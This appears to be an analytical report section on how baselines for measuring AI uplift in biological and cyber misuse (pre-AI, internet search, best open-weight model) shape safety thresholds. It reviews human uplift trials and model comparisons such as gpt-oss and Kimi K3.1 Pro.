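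Koessler and colleagues also argue that where AI worsens an existing risk, someone has to estimate that risk before setting the threshold. They argue for thresholds partly because companies have strong incentives to decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable. Writing down the limit beforehand makes this harder. With a post-AI baseline, the company commits to the threshold's wording in advance, but the actual limit depends on what other developers have released by the time of the assessment.

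### A baseline that never moves

A fixed baseline avoids drift but causes the opposite problem, because it flags models that add nothing to what anyone can download. Suppose that, after Model E is free, another developer finishes Model F, which also gives 85% success. Model F's uplift over internet search is 75 points, even though Model E already gives everyone the same success rate. Model G, a small model that gives 40% success, is much worse than the free alternative but still breaches the threshold under this baseline, with an uplift of 30 points.

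Under this threshold, any model that gives at least 35% success is permanently in breach. Once most new models reach 35%, the threshold no longer helps developers or regulators identify the releases that would make a difference. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal when an open model merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. On that view, Models F and G should both pass.

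*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes informational uplift in biology as large and "saturated". Leading models would therefore probably all breach a threshold that compared the information they provide with what people could find before AI, so that threshold may no longer distinguish between them. The paper describes uplift across all the steps of an attack as low and uncertain, with no steady rise from one generation of models to the next. A threshold for uplift across the whole attack could therefore still distinguish between models, even with an old baseline.

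The Frontier Model Forum has practical objections to a fixed baseline. Using one could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and careful developers may be unable to maintain it without industry-wide or international standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a comparison with 2023 would attribute some of those changes to the model.

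How serious this is depends on what happens after a breach. The Forum distinguishes between thresholds that identify a dangerous capability and thresholds that determine whether a model is safe enough to deploy with its safeguards in place. If a breach only requires the developer to add safeguards, then a fixed baseline means every strong model must have them, which is defensible. If a breach rules out release, the developer of Model F has to withhold it while attackers keep using Model E.

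The developer of a model with no uplift over its rivals may still deserve blame. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway because of the others, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. The developers of Models E and F are in a similar position because an attacker who uses one model could have used the other, so neither developer could have prevented the attack alone.

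### Which models belong in the baseline

"The best available model" is ambiguous, and the answer to each of Koessler and colleagues' questions about whose models to count can change the verdict. Suppose users succeed at a task 60% of the time with a new hosted model, 10% with internet search, 30% with the best open-weight model, 45% with a rival's hosted model and 55% with the developer's previous model. The new model's uplift is then 50, 30, 15 or 5 percentage points, depending on the baseline. It exceeds a 25-point threshold when compared with internet search or the open-weight model, but not when compared with the other two.

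Counting rivals' unreleased models in the baseline makes this worse. Suppose two companies have each built a model that gives 60% success, and the best available alternative gives 30%. Each model's uplift is 30 percentage points. But if each company assumes that the other is about to release, both can report an uplift of zero. Both then release, and success rises from 30% to 60%, an increase that neither company's assessment includes. Koessler and colleagues worry about this kind of mutual recklessness.

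Tse and colleagues suggest matching the precautions for an open-weight release to how it compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them calls for the most intensive testing and outside audits, while one well below them needs only lighter measures, such as a simplified evaluation. This saves effort on weak models, but the comparison is with models that may refuse to help an attacker. Suppose the best closed model gives 85% success with its safeguards removed and the best open-weight model gives 30%. A new open-weight model at 60% is well below the frontier, but it adds 30 points for anyone who can't get past the closed model's safeguards.

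A post-AI baseline also assumes that attackers use the best model available to them. Williams and colleagues doubt this, because attackers may not know which model is most useful, and switching from a hosted model to an open-weight one can be difficult. Suppose attackers who use a free model succeed 70% of the time, but only half of would-be attackers know about it and can run it. The rest use internet search and succeed 10% of the time, so the average success rate is 40%. A new hosted model that everyone can use, and that also gives 70% success, would show no uplift against the post-AI baseline even though it raises the average by 30 percentage points.

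Attackers can also use two models together. Suppose a free model and a new one each give 55% success alone but 80% in combination. By definition, uplift is measured by comparing a group that has only the free model with a group that has both, so here it is 25 percentage points, enough for a breach. Comparing the models' separate scores would suggest an uplift of zero. Williams and colleagues think it unlikely that combining two risky models would give an attacker no extra benefit.

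### Alaga and Chen on cumulative risk

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen, is the most direct treatment of the choice between fixed and moving baselines. Williams and colleagues cite it under another title, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* The inconsistent reporting that Alaga and Chen found has practical consequences. In the example above, the developer of Model E could truthfully report an uplift of either 75 points or 15, and a reader who didn't know the baseline couldn't interpret the number.

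Alaga and Chen mainly worry about a shift towards post-AI baselines. They argue that it can make each model appear "incrementally safe" while the total risk from AI development becomes unacceptable. The five-release example shows this pattern, which occurs only if free models keep improving on the dangerous task, attackers use them, and defences fall behind. If better defences cut the success rate by 15 points after each release, the total would stay where it was.

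*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* takes up the argument and adds that relying on shifting baselines may create a false sense of safety. It notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge systems by criteria set in advance against a stable baseline. It says it is still unsolved how to measure AI risk so that results are comparable between developers and also show any build-up of risk across all of them.

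Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A developer could easily follow the first recommendation by publishing both figures, though this would not settle which one to use when deciding on a release. Preparing to reduce the total risk is much harder. With a post-AI baseline, no single assessment will show when the total has become unacceptable, so someone has to track it separately and decide beforehand what level is unacceptable. Developers also can't reduce it alone, since none of them can recall an open-weight model that another company has published.

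## Controlled trials that compare AI users with internet users

Most real measurements of uplift come from controlled trials in which researchers let some people use an AI model and compare them with others who have only the internet. In these trials, the baseline $B$ in the uplift formula is web search alone.

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a model. Both groups do the same task, such as writing an attack plan, answering difficult questions or carrying out harmless laboratory work. Experts score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model, and the researchers compare the groups. Because random assignment makes the groups similar on average in ability and prior knowledge, the model is the most likely explanation for any large gap in scores.

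### The early trials

The first trials found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises them alongside a much larger trial at Amazon. Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research institute RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with the web alone and some with the web plus a model from summer 2023. They found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large). Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts in three groups and also found no significant uplift.

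A trial with 15 teams could detect only a very large effect, so these results were weak evidence that even the models of the time were safe.

Anthropic found a bigger effect in 2025, when it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 8 to 10 people per group. Gupta and colleagues report the results as ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

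A ratio alone does not give the uplift in percentage points. A ratio of 2.53 would mean a gain of 15 points if the control group had averaged 10%, and 46 points if it had averaged 30%. The size of the advantage also depends heavily on the baseline. Assuming that both ratios use the same control group, people with Opus 4 scored about 1.5 times as high as people with Sonnet 4, a much smaller advantage than they had over people with only the internet. Each group was so small that one or two unusual participants could have changed any of these figures considerably.

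Two laboratory pilots from 2025 were just as small. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift among 8 people. Romero-Severson and colleagues saw a trend in favour of AI among 10 people, but had too few participants to draw a conclusion.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a research organisation. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus, using harmless materials. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half of all participants were studying biological sciences. They had 39 four-hour sessions and received safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks.

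The researchers assigned 76 people to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Before the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people finished, the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect.

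This result is more informative if the threshold states uplift in percentage points than if it states it as a ratio. The counts imply an interval for AI's effect from roughly 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, which rules out a 25-point uplift in completing the core tasks with these models and these users. But success was rare, so the data are still compatible with AI making it more than twice as likely, or less than half as likely.

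The AI group did better on other measures, with higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture (growing and maintaining living cells), where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.

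After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group for 21 of them. This suggests a modest benefit, but both analyses were exploratory.

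Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits one possible explanation for the low uplift: laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by watching and doing. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) found another explanation in the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at one task in which participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before starting the practical work.

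The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of these 29 (41%) succeeded, so practical skill may have been less of an obstacle than the original figures suggested. The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find greater uplift. That is plausible, but the 41% is a success rate within the AI group, not an uplift, because people who only search the web may also get better advice.

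### Novices on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, found much larger effects on tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and worked through many written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and they typically completed one longer task, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

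The paper describes people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a ratio of about 3.5 and an uplift of about 12 percentage points.

The next table gives results from both trials in percentage points. Each row compares two groups on the same task, but the tasks differ too much to compare one trial with the other.

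| Trial and measure | Internet group | AI group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, all core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, human pathogen questions | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, a biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 |
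| Zhang and colleagues, long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 |

Raman and colleagues' 25-point test would produce different results for different rows, even though every row uses internet search as the baseline. They count a breach at any stage of an attack, so an evaluator who treated the pathogen questions or the coding task as a stage would find one, while an evaluator who looked only at completed laboratory work would not. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests and laboratory work. It recommends measuring access to information, planning, troubleshooting and physical execution separately.

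The long virology task is the exception among the computer-based tests. Both groups received a published paper that explained the method underlying the task. Zhang and colleagues think the models had less to add because participants only had to read the right literature instead of searching for it. If they are right, including one well-chosen document in the baseline removed most of the uplift. However, the evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

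On the virology and pathogen questions, novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet. But models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Measured uplift therefore depends partly on how well people use a model, and could rise as they gain experience, even if the models stay the same.

### Amazon's trial of attack plans

Gupta and colleagues ran their trial with 527 participants, most of whom had a basic scientific education but no expertise in the relevant field. The participants wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a traditional search engine or an Amazon model that had not yet been released. Experts scored the plans without knowing which tool each participant had used.

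The trial had three groups for each type of weapon. One group planned without the model for a day and then stopped. Another did the same, but revised its plans with the model on a second day. The third had the model from the start. This design let the researchers measure the model's help with writing a new plan separately from its help with improving an existing one. The first day lasted six hours and the second four.

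In the second measurement, nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of any improvement on the second day could come from having four more hours. However, Amazon counted uplift as material only if a model helped with both new and existing plans, so extra time alone could not produce a positive finding. The difference also had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, which is a lower threshold than 25 points on a 100-point scale.

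Only the radiological plans met these criteria. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift, and the chemical plans showed some improvement in operational planning but none in the science. Amazon added safeguards before wider release. It repeated the test and reports that the modified model no longer exceeded the threshold.

The experts also judged the instruction in the plans written with AI to be at least equivalent to an expert's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, which exceeded Amazon's limit for all four types. A model can therefore give expert-level instruction without adding much to what people can already find. Amazon's policy is to compare a model with "publicly available research or tools". For this model, Amazon's researchers took that to mean a search engine and gave the control group no open-weight model.

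### A comparison with an open-weight model

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models. The trial tested whether Reflection's new model, Beam, would help a novice more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Twenty people without scientific backgrounds each had five hours to write a plan for laboratory work on a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, relying only on the assigned model. An expert scored the plans, but nobody tested them in a laboratory.

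The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant.

The trial was designed to answer the question that matters for a post-AI baseline, but it is far too small to do so. It also had no internet-only group, so it cannot show how much either model adds to search. Reflection AI nevertheless concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The low scores suggest that most of these participants got little usable help. But if people with only a search engine had all scored zero, the one high score might have been a sign of uplift for a small minority.

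A full comparison needs one group using the internet alone, one using the best open-weight model and one using the new model. None of the recent trials described here had all three. Anthropic's 2024 trial had a third group, but the trial compared two versions of Claude 3, one with its usual safety training and one trained only to be helpful. Amazon's third group was used to measure revisions.

### When the control group uses AI

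A trial with an internet-only control group depends on keeping that group from using AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unsanctioned AI use in the control group among the main threats to such trials. It also cites interviews in which 16 researchers who had run such trials described shifting user baselines and wide differences in how well participants use AI.

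Hong and colleagues took the strictest precautions to keep the internet group from using AI. Participants worked on laptops and phones supplied by the study, and firewalls blocked AI companies' websites and the AI-written answers in search engines. The researchers also tracked computer use and told participants not to study at home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI anyway, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

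Zhang and colleagues relied more on participants' cooperation. They told the control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out its AI Overviews, and recorded all AI use on the study's own platform. They could not rule out AI use elsewhere but thought it unlikely, because most of the people answering written questions were hourly staff who worked in person and got no bonus for correct answers.

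Leakage of this kind usually makes uplift look smaller than it is. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group does. The control group's success rate is then a mixture of the two rates, and the measured uplift is

$$S(B+M) - \big[(1-\lambda)\,S(B) + \lambda\,S(B+M)\big] = (1-\lambda)\,U(M \mid B).$$

If true uplift is 30 points and one in five people in the control group uses AI, the trial will measure 24 points on average. The model would appear to fall below a 25-point threshold that it actually exceeds.

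By the same formula, leakage probably did not hide a very large effect in the laboratory trial. About 5% of the control group reportedly used AI, and even if they had used it fully, measured uplift would have fallen by only about a twentieth. Almost three quarters of the control group would have had to use AI for a true uplift of 25 points to appear as 7, the top of the interval for the core tasks. Participants may under-report breaking the rules, but probably not by that much.

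Low use in the AI group also reduces measured uplift. Some participants in the laboratory trial barely used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to AI, which is smaller than the effect of using it well, assuming that using it well helps. This is a reasonable measure for a typical novice, but it may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve.

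Trials can also overstate uplift because participants know whether they have AI, and people in the control group may try less hard if they think they have the inferior tools. In the laboratory trial, the internet group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped, while the AI group became less convinced that it had. Hong and colleagues found that both groups reported similar effort, which is somewhat reassuring.

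### What "internet only" means now

In 2021, a control group with a web browser worked almost without AI. Now researchers have to block AI from the control group's internet access, and they can only block some of it. A firewall can block chatbots and the AI-written summaries at the top of search pages, but it cannot easily block ordinary webpages that people wrote with AI. If those pages are accurate, they raise the control group's performance and reduce measured uplift, but if they are wrong, they can lower performance and increase measured uplift.

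Participants' earlier use of AI can also affect the results. Someone who has learned biology from a chatbot keeps that knowledge in the control group. Someone who normally asks a chatbot may have become worse at searching, which would lower the control group's score and raise measured uplift. Experience with AI also helps participants in the group that is allowed to use it. Random assignment spreads these differences evenly between the groups, but it does not produce a control group of people who have never used AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to groups, and Amazon tried to balance prior experience of AI across its groups.

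A trial whose control group uses only the internet is an imperfect test of OpenAI's threshold, which compares models with the tools available in 2021. The web of 2025 also contains useful material added since then, some of it written by AI. A trial with a 2025 control group will therefore probably understate uplift relative to 2021, unless people have become much worse at searching.

The restrictions can also block sources of help other than AI. In the laboratory trial, participants could read discussion forums but could not post in them, send email or use messaging. These rules applied to both groups, so the comparison was fair. But a real novice can ask other people for help, and AI may be more valuable to someone who cannot. In that respect, the trial may overstate uplift relative to the ordinary internet.

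Leakage biases a trial only if the aim is to measure uplift over an internet without AI. If the aim is to measure what a new model adds to the tools people use, AI-written search answers belong in the baseline, and blocking them makes uplift look too large. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the people in the comparison have help from AI. Researchers have to settle this before deciding whether a control participant who reads an AI Overview has broken the rules.

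### The case for and against internet search

The best argument for using internet search as the baseline is that researchers can use it now, unlike the tools of 2021, and still measure something close to the total effect of AI. Search also changes more slowly than the best free model, so an internet-only baseline is more stable. Most novices know how to search, but they may not be able to run a large open-weight model.

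The argument against an internet-only baseline is that attackers can use free AI too. If participants with a new model score 30 points higher than those with only internet search, the model could add 30 points to what attackers can do, or it could add nothing because a free model already provides the same help. An internet-only trial cannot distinguish between these cases, so it cannot show what releasing the new model would change.

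Neither kind of comparison measures the risk of a real attack. Trial participants have no harmful intent, and researchers usually remove some of the hardest parts of the work. The laboratory trial did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and it split the process into separate tasks. Amazon's experts estimated whether written plans would succeed because nobody could test them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that organised groups can combine skills and equipment, so results for lone novices may not apply to them. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they start with more expertise, but even a small gain for them could matter more.

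Trials also go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial used models that were among the best available in mid-2025, and a low result for them is not good evidence about newer models. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability for biological and chemical risk, including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient.

Adding an open-weight group would address the main objection to using internet search as the baseline, but it could make a trial much more expensive. Suppose 10% of people succeed with search, 35% with the best open-weight model and 40% with a new model. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 30 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 30-point difference between search and the new model. To detect the 5-point difference between the two models, they need nearly 1,500 per group, far more than any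 of these trials recruited. Researchers can test the models themselves on the same questions at a small fraction of the cost, but those tests don't measure how well people do with the models.

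## Tests of a new model against models already available

A developer can test models directly, without recruiting people, and repeat the tests whenever a rival releases something new. To apply a post-AI baseline in this way, the developer lists the models an attacker could already use, gives them and the new model the same tasks, and subtracts. On a single test, the gap is

$$D = q(M) - \max_i\, q(A_i),$$

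where $q(M)$ is the new model's score and $q(A_i)$ is the score of the $i$-th available model. A gap near zero suggests that releasing the new model would give attackers little they don't already have. The gap isn't uplift, because no people take part. Two models with equal scores could help a novice to different degrees if one explains itself better or is easier to run.

A developer running several tests also has to decide whether to compare the new model with the same rival on all of them. Suppose one free model scores 60 on planning and 30 on troubleshooting, another scores 30 and 60, and the new model scores 60 on both. The new model only ties the best rival on each test, but it beats either rival alone by 30 points on one of the tests. Comparing against the best rival on each test makes sense for an attacker who switches between models, but it understates what the new model offers someone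 who uses only one.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how dangerous the larger one could become, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Because OpenAI would have few ways to intervene once people had downloaded the model, they gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to "differential harm", meaning the change in harmful capability relative to existing technology.

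The researchers tuned the model to estimate a worst case in biology and cybersecurity, in which an attacker has technical expertise and a budget of millions of dollars but lacks the means to build a comparable model from scratch. On one biology test, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned version scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

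The researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, which OpenAI hosts. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. Attackers can't get that version, but it gives an upper estimate of what they could obtain by getting round o3's safeguards.

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own, and SecureBio ran four more. The table shows how the tuned version of gpt-oss did.

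| Biology test | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | About level with Kimi K2 | 1 point higher |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Too close to all three to separate | Lower |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Significantly higher | Lower |
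| SecureBio's tests, on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | About level |

Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking are missing from the last row because they came out after SecureBio finished its analysis, so part of the baseline was already out of date when OpenAI released gpt-oss.

For cybersecurity, the researchers used hacking puzzles and simulated computer networks, and compared gpt-oss only with o3. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the puzzles, and no model completed a simulated network without hints. The comparison with o3 doesn't show how much gpt-oss added to what the open-weight models of the time could already do. In a later evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, gpt-oss scored 49.5 on one cyber test and 42.2 on another, while DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 35.5 and 36.0. The gaps of 14 and 6 points are larger than the one on SecureBio's biology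 tests, but NIST did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking in the same table.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but "does not significantly advance frontier capabilities". The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

They did not say what size of gap would have been too large. Some of their confidence intervals were several points wide, so a true gap of 4 points could easily look like no gap. A developer who wants to show that a new model adds almost nothing should first choose the largest gap it is willing to ignore, then run enough tests to show that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

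### How tuning only one model affects the gap

OpenAI did not tune the rival open-weight models in the same way or give them the same tools, so the study underestimates how dangerous they could become. Let $t$ be the number of points that equivalent tuning would add to the best rival. OpenAI may also have failed to get everything out of gpt-oss, so let $h$ be the number of points that a more capable attacker could add to its score. Then

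$$\text{true worst-case gap} = \text{measured gap} + h - t.$$

If gpt-oss has a measured lead of 4 points and tuning would add 6 points to the rival's score, gpt-oss actually trails by 2 points when $h$ is zero and leads by 3 when $h$ is 5.

Wallace and colleagues expect most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss, which would make the measured gap an overestimate. That is plausible, since they used OpenAI's own training methods on gpt-oss and nothing equivalent on the models they compared it with. It makes the small gap they found in biology more convincing. But they also list reasons why $h$ might not be zero, including small training sets and fairly simple tools, and they could not measure either quantity.

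The closest like-for-like comparison used the released version of gpt-oss without web browsing. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near its level. This result is relevant to people who use models without tuning them, but assessing uplift for a team that can tune a model would require comparing tuned versions of both, which nobody did.

The study did not tune the rival models, so their scores are too low to show what attackers could already do with them. This baseline is cautious for estimating how much danger gpt-oss adds, but a government that used it to measure existing danger would underestimate the threat.

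### The same company's 2021 baseline

OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools of 2021, so it covers all the help a novice would get from the model, even if other models offer the same help. The comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models instead estimates what releasing one model would change. Uplift will usually be larger against the 2021 baseline, because the best open-weight models of 2025 were more useful than the tools of 2021.

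Wallace and colleagues addressed the threshold indirectly, by comparing gpt-oss with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model no more capable than o3 should also be below High. This inference is strongest for cybersecurity, where gpt-oss scored lower than o3. There was less room for error in biology, because the tuned model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. In July 2025, OpenAI had begun to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biology.

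The study describes the threshold as "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" and leaves out the year. Someone reading only the study could easily assume that "counterfactual" refers to the open-weight models in its charts.

In OpenAI's assessment, gpt-oss was acceptable on both baselines, so the company did not have to choose between them. If open-weight rivals had already reached High and gpt-oss had only matched them, the release would have changed little on the post-AI baseline. On the 2021 baseline, gpt-oss would still have been High, and OpenAI would have needed strong safeguards before releasing it, although many of the usual safeguards don't work on a downloaded model.

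Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace, and that developers would need new ways to release them safely. They also warned that a series of releases could raise open-weight capability to High or Critical without any single large jump, so they wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

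### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage. The extra training made the model better at hacking. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material mixed in with its general training data and tasks. The company removed that material for the open-weight release but kept general coding tasks.

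Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test in which models exploit real software flaws in a controlled setting. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks.

| Comparison model | Its score | Difference for K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | +47.7 points |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% | −9.5 points |
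| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | −4.7 points |

A comparison with only the predecessor would show a very large increase in hacking ability. That increase measures how far Moonshot's own open-weight models have advanced, and it would matter most to an attacker who had been using K3. It doesn't measure what the release changed for an attacker who could already run V4.1-Flash.

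Comparing K3.1 Pro with the unfiltered version measures how well a safeguard worked. It does not measure uplift, because the unfiltered version was never available to attackers. The safeguard doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model could still do most of what the unfiltered one could. A developer can always make this comparison look better by starting from a more dangerous model, so a large reduction in capability does not prove that the released model is safe.

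The test counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. If attempts were independent and all tasks were equally hard, the released model would overtake the unfiltered version's 90.5% by its fifth attempt. But a model that has failed a task three times is more likely to fail again, so it would probably need more than five. Even so, an attacker with time to retry loses less from the filtering than the 9.5-point difference suggests.

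Such with-and-without comparisons are useful because the effect of removing training material is hard to predict. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that its biology scores were similar to those of o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without those cuts.

Of the three comparisons, only the one with V4.1-Flash approximates a post-AI baseline. K3.1 Pro was 4.7 points behind V4.1-Flash, but would have been 4.8 points ahead without the filtering. A rule against exceeding the best open-weight model would therefore have allowed the filtered version and blocked the unfiltered one.

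The result also depends on what DeepSeek had released. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in July 2026, UK and US government testers found that K3 outperformed another leading Chinese model on offensive cyber tasks and set a new high for open-weight models. If K3 had still been the best free model in October, the same K3.1 Pro weights would have scored almost 48 points above the baseline on Moonshot's test and looked like a dramatic advance.

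K3 received mixed verdicts in July. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2% on the governments' test of exploit development, while the top US models, which are closed, averaged 76.2%. K3 thus raised the open-weight baseline but remained 44 points below that average. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits, so attackers who could run it could use the capability the testers measured.

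#### Moonshot's rule for release

Moonshot says it aims to avoid open-weight releases that push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Despite the word "absolute", this limit is relative, because the frontier is the capability of the best existing models.

If the frontier includes only open-weight models, the limit permits no increase over the best of them, whereas a 25-point threshold would permit quite a large one. The limit is much looser if the frontier also includes closed models. Moonshot seems to have had closed models in mind, since it justified the release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro trailed proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. If those models scored above 90.5% on its test, even the unfiltered version would have met the limit.

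Under the looser reading, Moonshot's limit rises whenever another company releases a stronger hosted model. Moonshot's models could therefore remain weaker than the best closed models and still add a great deal to what attackers can use without supervision.

OpenAI tuned its own model but not its rivals' models, which tends to exaggerate the gap. Moonshot's 81% figure, by contrast, is for K3.1 Pro as released, so it doesn't show how well the model would do if other people trained it further. The unfiltered version's 90.5% roughly indicates how much capability a well-resourced team might recover. If such a team recovered all of it, K3.1 Pro would again be ahead of V4.1-Flash, unless someone improved V4.1-Flash as well.

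### The case for the best available model as the baseline

The main argument for this baseline is that withholding a model prevents little misuse if an equally good one is free, because an attacker will probably use the best tool available. There is already evidence that free models can meaningfully help with cyberattacks. Lawfare describes open-weight models as extremely useful for organising various offensive tasks, and cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5 performed competitively with leading closed models on structured offensive tasks.

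A second argument is that rules should be proportionate. Open-weight models let people keep sensitive data on their own computers, adapt AI to languages that large companies neglect, and do safety research that requires access to the weights. Moonshot argues that they also help organisations check and secure their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. Blocking a release that adds almost no risk gives up these benefits while barely improving safety. A post-AI baseline lets developers and regulators save their most expensive tests for models that would noticeably increase the risk.

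Both arguments are persuasive when the decision is whether to release one more model, provided that people can actually use the rival model in the comparison. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, and few people have the hardware to run a model that large themselves. If another developer released a model with the same hacking score that ran on an ordinary computer, the gap on Moonshot's test would be zero, but many more people could use the capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparison has this weakness, because it treats test scores as the only factor in marginal risk and ignores how easy a model is to run or tune.

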